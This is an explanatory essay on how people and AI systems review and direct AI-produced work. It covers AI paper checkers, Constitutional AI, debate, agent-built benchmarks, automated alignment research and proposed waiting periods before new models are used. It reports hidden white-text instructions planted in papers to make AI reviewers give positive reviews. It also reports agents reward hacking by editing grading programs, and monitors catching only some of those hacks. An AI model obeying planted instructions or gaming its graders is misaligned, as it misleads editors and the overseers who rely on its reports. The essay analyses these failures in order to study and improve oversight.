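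The Paper Assistant Tool splits a paper into sections and uses more computing power on the difficult ones. An AI agent checks each section with access to the full paper, and another combines the reports, removes duplicates and searches the web for signs of invented references. Jayaram and colleagues argue against just asking one model to read the paper ten times. If each reading produces ten complaints and has a 10% chance of finding the critical error, someone has to sort through about 100 complaints to find one that matters.

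They tested the tool on 26 papers in mathematics and computer science with 29 known errors in equations or proofs, which had led to corrections or retractions. It found 26 of the errors (89.7%). The same underlying model found 16 (55.2%) when given a single prompt. An AI system graded the reports, and one of the researchers checked every grade.

Because every paper in the test contained an error, the test couldn't measure how often the tool finds fault with correct work. Authors who tried the tool before submitting to two conferences reported that it had called correct proofs or arguments wrong. This was one of their three most frequent complaints, and the only one Google hadn't yet addressed when it described the trial. Only 56% of respondents at the theory conference and 65% at the machine learning conference considered the feedback mostly or entirely factual.

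Yet more than 90% of respondents at both conferences found the tool mostly or very helpful. Authors know their own proofs, so they can quickly dismiss a mistaken objection and still benefit from a correct one. At the theory conference, 12% of respondents said the tool had exposed a gap in their theoretical results that took more than an hour to fix, as did 35% at the machine learning conference. These figures come from only 857 responses, compared with more than 4,700 reviewed submissions, and authors who liked the tool may have been more likely to reply.

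False alarms would be a bigger problem for a journal editor who doesn't know the proofs. Suppose 60 of 1,000 papers contain a serious error, and a tool catches 90% of those errors but also flags a correct proof in 20% of the sound papers. It would raise 54 justified alarms and 188 false ones, so an editor who rejected every flagged paper would mostly be rejecting sound work.

### Whether a person with an AI beats the better of the two

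A person and an AI system often do better together than the person would alone, but it is harder for them to beat the better of the two working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the combinations did worse than the better partner alone by 0.23 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant loss.

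| Results included | Average gain or loss against the better partner, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Tasks that involve making a decision | −0.27 |
| Tasks that involve creating something | +0.19 |
| The person alone beats the AI alone | +0.46 |
| The AI alone beats the person alone | −0.54 |

The gain on creative tasks was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, though it was clearly better than the result for decisions.

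Two of the experiments show how the pattern can arise. In sorting images of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. The people who knew birds could presumably tell when to overrule the AI. Those judging hotel reviews did little better than chance, so when they overruled the AI, they often replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

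This is discouraging for human review of AI systems that are better than their reviewers. But most of the experiments gave people an AI's verdict to accept or reject, whereas a critic like CriticGPT gives them a specific claim to check. Confirming that a program fails on a certain input is easier than deciding whether the whole program is sound. The experiments also used AI systems from before July 2023.

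Newer trials have had mixed results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with only the usual reference works. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The researchers had written its prompt carefully, while the doctors had no training in using GPT-4, so training might have narrowed the gap.

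MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women, used AI mainly to set how many radiologists examined each scan. Two examined the scans that the AI rated as high-risk, and one examined the rest. In 2025, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues reported that this detected 29% more cancers than the standard practice of two radiologists for every scan, with 44% less reading work. The trial shows that AI can improve review by directing people's attention, even when people make the final decisions. It had no group in which AI worked alone, so it doesn't show that radiologists and AI together did better than AI alone would have.

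In Sankaralingam's *Can LLMs Perform Deep Technical Comprehension of Computer Architecture Papers?* (2026), ten researchers compared two critiques of each of 20 papers, one by a colleague and one by an AI system. They preferred the AI's critique 15 times and the colleague's four times, with one tie. When they preferred the colleague's, it was often because the AI had confidently made a false claim or had listed many points without saying which mattered. The study did not measure the critiques' accuracy.

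### Constitutional AI

In 2022, Anthropic went beyond helping raters and replaced them for one part of their job, judging which answers are harmful. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, started with a model that RLHF had made helpful, even towards people with bad intentions. The researchers wrote a short list of principles, the "constitution", and used it in two stages. In the first, the model corrects its own answers:

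1. The model answers a harmful request. Asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app.
2. The researchers' prompt gives it a principle, picked at random from the list, and asks what is wrong with the answer. The model replies that breaking into someone's network invades their privacy.
3. The model rewrites its answer to fix the problem. It goes through up to four rounds of criticism and revision.
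4. The researchers train a model to imitate the revised answers.

In the second stage, an AI judge does the work of the raters:

1. The newly trained model writes two answers to each harmful request.
2. The judge reads both, along with a principle, and estimates which answer fits it better.
3. A reward model learns from these comparisons, and from human comparisons of how helpful answers are. The rest is ordinary RLHF.

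The judge gives a probability instead of a single vote. If it gives answer A an 80% probability, the reward model learns to score A about 1.4 points above the other answer, just as if 80 of 100 raters had chosen A. When the judge wrote out its reasoning before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0% or 100%. The researchers got better behavior by limiting them to between 40% and 60%, which kept the score gap to about 0.4 at most.

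Crowdworkers who talked to the finished models found the constitutional ones less harmful than those trained on human judgements of harm. The constitutional models were also less evasive, because they tended to explain their objections instead of just refusing. But replacing the human raters didn't prevent over-optimisation. A model trained for too long began adding stock reassurances to its replies, such as that users were "valid, valued, and cared for".

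Constitutional AI moves human judgement from individual answers to rules. The AI judge made about 183,000 comparisons using 16 principles. People can read, debate and change those principles, which they can't do with the unwritten preferences behind thousands of separate votes. However, the model has to interpret the principles, and if it misinterprets what counts as harmful, it may repeat the mistake in thousands of comparisons. In the first stage, the model's criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, although its revised answers were still generally less harmful than the originals. Someone who approved the principles without reading a sample of the results would not have known this.

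Anthropic's current constitution states how Claude should act and why, and the company also trains models on the reasons behind good behavior. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) used older Claude models to study how far such training carries over. After they trained a model to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas, its own misconduct fell almost to zero in a test where it faced fictional dilemmas itself. Training on documents about the constitution also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems that behave well.

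Training on cases that closely resembled the test also raised the test score, but it did not improve the model's behavior in separate audits. A developer looking only at the test would have seen progress with either kind of training. These results support teaching a model the reasons for a rule, but near-perfect behavior in one fictional test is weak evidence of how often a newer model will misbehave in real work.

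### Shared blind spots and reviewers that authors can fool

The main objection to AI reviewers is that they may miss the same faults as the AI systems they review. Two models trained on similar text can hold the same false belief. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time in one large set of test results. The overlap was greater among more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so using another company's model as the reviewer is only a partial solution.

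If an AI system's work contains 100 faults, a reviewer that catches 80% of them leaves 20. But if 30 of the faults come from a false belief that the reviewer shares, it misses those 30 and catches 80% of the other 70, leaving 44. A second reviewer with the same belief could catch some of the 14 other faults that the first one missed, but none of the 30.

A study of mathematics papers may show this effect, or may show AI review working well. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) reports that researchers used OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to look for counterexamples to the main theorems of papers that had not yet been peer reviewed. It reported major errors in about 6% of 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026, but in only two of 137 papers (1.5%) from the following two months. The earlier rate would have produced about eight, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

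Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician who worked on the study, thinks that many authors now check their papers with AI and correct the errors it finds, which would mean that the papers have improved. But more than a quarter of the recent papers acknowledged using AI, and Gehrunger points out that a model may have more trouble finding errors in AI-written arguments, so the reviewing model may be missing more of them. It would help to have mathematicians carefully check a sample of the papers in which the model found nothing.

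People can also game an AI reviewer on purpose. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers with hidden instructions to AI systems, such as to give only a positive review. Some of the instructions were in white text, invisible to a human reader. A year later, *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) described the problem as unsolved. A model in training could exploit an AI judge without planning to, and the judges that changed their verdicts when Wu merely told them the other answer was better would be easy to exploit.

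This matters more as AI reviewers come closer to making decisions. Jayaram and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote 21% of the reviews for a major machine learning conference in 2026, against the conference's rules. Springer Nature and Google DeepMind are developing a tool for peer reviewers (Times Higher Education, *Google DeepMind and Springer Nature to create AI peer review tool*, 2026). The companies say it will relieve the strain of growing submissions while upholding editorial standards. Human reviewers can ignore a hidden instruction if they check the tool's comments, but they pass the manipulation on if they paste those comments straight into a report.

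One approach to scalable oversight is to have two AI models argue for different answers while a human judges. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about a story. The judges had not read the story, but they could see which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. They picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. More persuasive debaters also made judges more accurate, the opposite of what Wen and colleagues found with a single model arguing for its own answer. A false argument is harder to sustain when an opponent with access to the story can attack it. But if both debaters share a false belief, neither will point it out.

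### Testing AI reviewers on planted errors

Supporters of AI review can reply that human reviewers have blind spots too, and that an AI reviewer's are easier to measure. A company can plant 1,000 errors in sound work and find out within hours how many the AI catches, what kinds it misses and how often it flags correct work. The company can repeat the test whenever the model changes. Few people would agree to take such a test every month, and those who knew they were being tested would probably read more carefully than usual.

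The result depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones. The bugs that contractors planted for CriticGPT were more serious on average than ChatGPT's own, and harder for people to spot. Planted errors are also limited to kinds that somebody thought of. In the invented example with 100 faults, a test might include no errors caused by the shared false belief. The measured catch rate would then be 80%, when the true rate is 56%.

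McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to plant errors that look more like a model's own mistakes. Another option is to use real faults that were found in other ways, as Anthropic did with its past incidents and Google did with retracted papers. This leaves out mistakes that nobody has discovered, and a model may have read about a famous retraction during training. For AI-written work, the most informative cases are probably faults that the AI reviewer missed and that a failed program, a proof checker or an experiment later exposed. A company that keeps a record of these can see which kinds of work still need a human reviewer.

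## Research carried out jointly by people and AI agents

In research, people can review work an AI agent has already done, but they can also take part earlier by choosing the problem, planning experiments with the agent and changing course as results come in. In December 2025, Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster of Meta's FAIR laboratory argued that developers should build AI systems specifically for this kind of partnership. They call the approach co-improvement because people and AI systems work together at each step and both improve.

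### The case for co-improvement

Weston and Foerster present co-improvement as an alternative to recursive self-improvement, and say that it would be both faster and safer.

Weston and Foerster argue that joint research would be faster because people and AI systems are still good at different things. Major advances in AI have often paired new data with a new method. ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures, made possible the success of the neural network AlexNet, and RLHF needed collections of instructions and human judgements. Researchers tried many approaches that failed before they found these combinations, so an AI partner that helped them search would speed up the field. Developers have made AI much better at coding by working hard on it. Weston and Foerster want similar effort on brainstorming, designing experiments and analysing errors with people, including benchmarks for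 these skills.

The safety argument is that people who take part in every step have more chances to steer the research. A fully autonomous system might pursue a version of "solving AI" that leaves out what people need.

Weston and Foerster's position paper reports no experiments, and its claim about speed may eventually stop being true. They say that AI isn't yet mature enough to improve itself unaided, but they expect it to overtake people in more and more areas. If co-improvement succeeds, they expect it to produce a superintelligent system that can improve itself, as the autonomous route would, but with people having guided its development.

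### Whether human judgement limits discovery

Leading reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton see human judgement as an obstacle to discovery. In their 2025 essay on what they call the era of experience, excerpted in *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they object to rewards based on "human prejudgement", in which an expert decides whether an agent's action is good. They think such rewards usually put "an impenetrable ceiling" on performance. According to *AI has grown beyond human knowledge, says Google's DeepMind unit*, this is because the agent can't discover better strategies "underappreciated by the human rater". They want agents to learn from what happens when they act.

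Suppose an AI system initially proposes two battery designs equally often, and 70% of experts prefer the conventional one. The unconventional one would last twice as long, but nobody builds it. RLHF with a typically small β will make the system propose the conventional design almost every time. Building both batteries would correct the mistake, but collecting more expert opinions would only confirm it.

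Most of the earlier review failures involved people approving bad work. Silver and Sutton's objection applies even to careful experts, who may reject work that is better than they realise.

Human judgment limits AI less than it may seem to, since people can recognise many things they couldn't produce, such as Hopper's backflip. The limit is also weaker when people judge results instead of plans. In AlphaEvolve, a strange idea that works gets a high score whatever an engineer would have thought of it. People still decide what the score should measure, and experience alone can't settle that.

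Weston and Foerster's reply is mostly about safety. They quote Silver and Sutton's admission that autonomous learning "provides fewer opportunities for humans to intervene", but that doesn't answer the argument about the ceiling. A better answer is that joint research needn't have this ceiling if experiments settle which ideas work, though it will if researchers veto every idea that looks odd to them before anyone tests it.

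### An agent that builds benchmarks

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested how much human direction adds when an AI agent builds a benchmark for other AI agents. This is hard to automate because there is no obvious way to score the result. A benchmark is useless unless some models fail it, but if they all fail, it may be broken.

Their system works in rounds:

1. The agent, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, decides what to measure and writes ten tasks, with grading rules and a reference solution for each.
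2. Two models attempt the tasks. One is Muse Spark 1.1 itself and the other is much weaker.
3. AI judges check whether the benchmark measures what it is supposed to, and whether it is correct, feasible and useful.
4. The agent revises the hardest version that the judges have accepted so far. It does this for ten rounds.

In one run, the agent got no human direction and chose its own subject. In two others, people told it to build a test of whether a paper's authors have answered a reviewer's criticism. The brief direction was a single sentence, and the detailed direction was a full specification and sources that people had selected. Lower scores mean a harder benchmark, and the last two models in the table were not used to build it.

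| Human direction | Muse Spark 1.1 | Nemotron | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (agent chose the subject) | 90 | 80 | 98.0 |
| Brief | 84.4 | 81 | 83.1 |
| Detailed | 43.5 | 39.1 | 65.9 |

Detailed direction made the benchmark much harder for all three models. Brief direction made it harder for Claude Opus 5 but made almost no difference for Nemotron. The increase in difficulty was smaller on a second subject, whether an AI system avoids proposing research ideas that have already failed. On that subject, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.7 with brief direction and 84.4 with detailed direction.

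The comparison against no direction is the weakest part of the study. It rests on a single run, and because the agent picked its own subject, the result of 98.0 may partly reflect an easy topic. Comparing brief with detailed direction is fairer because the subject stays the same, but the detailed version also came with the selected sources, so the study can't separate the value of good instructions from that of good material.

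Ten tasks per benchmark is also a small sample. If scores on individual tasks had a standard deviation of 30 points, the difference between two benchmark averages would have a standard error of about 13. The 15-point drop in Claude Opus 5's score with brief direction could then easily be due to chance, but the 32-point drop with detailed direction probably wouldn't be. Weston is one of the senior authors, so the team had a stake in finding that people matter. The team says it expects the pattern to change as models improve, and Meta already had newer models than Muse Spark 1.1 when the paper came out.

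The judges mattered as well as the people. The first three versions from the undirected run all scored 100 with Muse Spark, so the scores couldn't show whether the agent was making progress, but the judges found fewer faults in the third than in the first. In one case they found that files meant to be neutral evidence gave away the answers. They also rejected the lowest-scoring version so far in a run with detailed direction, because it failed their feasibility test. However, Muse Spark 1.1 was the judge, the author and one of the test-takers, so it may have overlooked faults that came from its own false beliefs.

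### Three instructions in the middle of a run

The cleanest evidence in the study comes from a third benchmark, in which AI systems repair faults that make a model train badly without producing an error message. The agent had detailed direction from the start, but after five rounds it seemed to be stuck, with Muse Spark still scoring above 92. The researchers then split the run in two. One copy continued unaided, and the other received three instructions:

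- Give the test-taker a job that lasts several hours.
- Build the task from the complete original files, not from shortened stand-ins.
- Grade a repair by testing how the program behaves, instead of using a fixed checker.

| Model taking the test | Unaided copy | Guided copy |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 88.1 | 64.2 |
| Muse Glimmer | 85.6 | 54.2 |
| Nemotron | 83.8 | 48.8 |

Both copies had the same agent, subject and sources, so none of these can explain the gap. But the comparison comes from one split of one run, and another pair of continuations might have differed less.

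The person noticed that the tasks were artificial and short, and knew how to make them more like real work. None of the three instructions concerned what to measure. This counts against the common prediction that people will soon only set goals and leave the methods to AI. It also shows that a useful intervention can take little human time if someone who knows the field looks at the results at the right moment.

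A reviewer who looks only at an agent's results may not notice that it got a good score by cheating. Li and colleagues collected records of 169 research runs that contained reward hacking, such as changing the grading program so that it counted only the best attempt instead of the average. A typical record was over a million characters long and contained 264 commands, only one of which was a hack. That is too much for a research supervisor to read, so the researchers asked AI models to find the hacks. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored about 65 out of 100 on a measure that falls both when a model misses hacks and when it flags legitimate commands. In 128 of the records, an AI model had inserted the hack into a run that had none, and such hacks may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

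### Anthropic's automated alignment research

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents ran a research project from start to finish. The agents studied whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which is a problem in scalable oversight. They proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with one another.

The score was the share of a performance gap that they closed:

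(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The gap is the difference between how well the weak supervisor does by itself and how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of it in roughly a week, while the agents closed 97%. If the weak supervisor's accuracy were 60% and the strong model's were 90%, the researchers would have reached about 67% and the agents about 89%.

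The agents worked for 800 hours in total, and their computing cost about $18,000. Two people working a normal week would have spent about 80 hours, so the comparison doesn't show who would do better in equal time. But the difference in hours hardly matters to a company that can run many agents at once.

Anthropic says that people's only meaningful role was to set the direction. They chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The successful method closed 97% of the gap in a small test but didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. The small test alone couldn't show whether the problem was nearly solved, so somebody had to try the method outside it to find out.

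Agents do best when people have already set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks the new model to make the program faster without breaking it. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged 52-fold in April 2026.

### Choosing the next step

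Anthropic also studied a kind of judgement that is harder to score. It collected 129 moments in real research sessions when the researcher had taken a detour, and showed Claude models only the work up to that point. Each model proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, decided whether the suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. It rated the suggestion better 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview.

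These figures can't show that Claude has better judgement than researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researchers had gone wrong. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This result also makes it less likely that the judge simply favoured other Claude models.

If every decision in a research project belonged to one of these two groups, over two-thirds of the researcher's decisions would have to be detours for the model's suggestion to be better more than half the time (0.64 × 0.68 + 0.20 × 0.32 = 0.50). A competent researcher would therefore do worse by handing over every decision. Asking the model only when about to take a detour would help a lot, but people rarely recognize a detour in advance.

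A more practical arrangement is for the model to propose an alternative at every step and for the researcher to choose. This depends on how well researchers recognise the better suggestion, which Anthropic's study didn't test. In the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, people working with an AI often did worse than the AI alone if they couldn't tell when to overrule it.

### Designing experiments

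In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compared AI models with human experts at designing a series of experiments. They define "research taste" as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and their test covers the last two.

Each of its eight tasks is a problem in AI research, such as choosing training data. To keep taste separate from programming skill, the researcher under test, whether a person or a model, only describes experiments and reads reports. The same AI agent writes and runs the code for everyone. The researcher can use a single high-end chip for 40 hours, and a program scores the result. At least two experts tried each task without AI help in planning, and the best attempt became the standard to beat. The 24 experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford.

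If an expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, so the recent improvement is mainly in how quickly models reach a good result.

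Several findings suggest what people can still add. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied by chance, and later ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the fall could be due to chance, and the experts used for comparison had known how their work would be scored. But deciding how to measure progress is often part of real research.

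Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model look for new ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions. It found no component that wasn't already in published work. The human experts' submissions contained no new components either. Of those, 72% combined known methods, 20% followed a known recipe and 8% changed a known method.

TasteVal had no group in which experts and models planned experiments together, so its results can't show whether a person with Opus 5.5 would beat Opus 5.5 alone. Weston and Foerster's claim about speed depends on that comparison. Of the studies here, only the one by Li and colleagues compares an agent with and without human direction on the same project.

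### How long the human advantage could last

People seem to contribute most by choosing problems, deciding what counts as success and noticing when a good score means little. AI systems have made choosing problems more pressing, because Anthropic's staff now have far more ideas and prototypes than they can pursue.

Anthropic suspects that research taste may be another ability that AI lacks at first and later acquires, as happened with explaining jokes. It adds that AI doesn't need great taste to speed up research, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If agents do nearly all of this work, each person can direct much more research.

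The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that self-improvement loses some of its effect at each step. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) models one way this could happen. When a method produces a gain in a small experiment, only part of that gain survives at large scale, and only part of what survives improves what people care about, such as how useful the AI is. For example, if a method gives a 10% gain in a small experiment, 70% of that gain survives scaling up, and half of what survives is a real improvement, the final gain is 3.5%.

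Agents can practise the scaling step because they can measure the outcome. The last step is harder to learn because its outcome may appear only after people have used the system for some time. The model therefore assumes that AI's judgement improves six times as fast on scaling as on real value. On this assumption, AI able to do nearly all office work arrives in February 2029. If both kinds of judgement improve at the faster rate, it arrives in June 2027. The dates depend on many other guesses, but the 20-month difference shows how much it matters whether AI can learn to tell a real improvement from a good score.

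Most measurements so far can't settle this. Discussing METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lorica points out that much of the evidence for faster progress comes from tasks with clear answers. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into a published forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation and warn that progress may slow if skill at choosing problems improves more slowly than skill at designing experiments.

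### When a human step only costs time

As long as human direction improves the results, a company has a commercial reason to keep it. Once agents do as well alone, human direction only delays the work, and by Amdahl's law the human step takes up a growing share of the total time as the agents speed up.

Weston and Foerster's two arguments therefore support each other only while people contribute to performance. They want people to remain necessary to all decisions. If AI overtakes people at every research task, people will be necessary only because someone requires their involvement. A company that imposed this requirement on itself would risk falling behind. Anthropic makes a similar point about pausing, which it says would accomplish much less if one laboratory did it alone.

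In November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed making one such delay compulsory. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that stopping AI development is infeasible and undesirable, but he wants to slow down its most dangerous stretch. Companies already use AI for routine parts of AI research, so a complete ban on this would be unrealistic. Under his proposal, a company would have to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could extend the wait substantially.

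Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Amodei said this could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

Critics mostly object that the waiting period is too short. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. In their simulations, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because research continues during the wait with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

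For example, suppose the old model makes research twice as fast as people working without AI, and the new one makes it 2.2 times as fast. If the company waits 60 days to use the new model, it does 120 days' worth of unaided work in that time instead of 132. With the new model, it can make up the missing 12 days' worth in five or six days. Such losses add up over many models and are larger when each model is a bigger advance on the last.

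Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, even if it began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement. Lifland welcomes the idea but wants a longer wait. The group would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and seek an international agreement, because it thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is harsher about the 14 days and compares the plan to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

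These criticisms are convincing if the aim is to gain years. The estimates all come from the same group's forecasting model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. A short wait could still be worthwhile because it gives people time to find faults in a model before it helps build the next one, though how they use the time matters more for this than how many days they have.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, had described a stricter version earlier that month. A developer would send an independent auditor a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, which would show later whether anyone had changed them. For a fixed number of days after that, staff could use the model only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, since some faults appear only when a model works for a long time or alongside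 many copies of itself. A new model would have to wait if it was substantially more capable than the last one to complete the process, so a company couldn't avoid the rule by releasing a long series of small upgrades. Training could continue during the wait, partly because a ban would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

Amodei's version restricts only research on capabilities, which leaves some cases unclear. A model that finds errors in training data might make its successor both safer and more capable, and a company under pressure could call the work safety research. Allowing only safety tests is easier to enforce, but it would keep the best available model out of useful safety research.

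A fixed wait doesn't depend on people being better than AI at anything, so it could stay in place even after they lost their advantage in research. But it would end on schedule even if nobody had understood the new model. The alternative is to wait until the developer meets a condition, such as its researchers being able to explain the results the next model will build on. That would do more to keep people involved in the research, but someone other than the developer would have to decide when the condition had been met.
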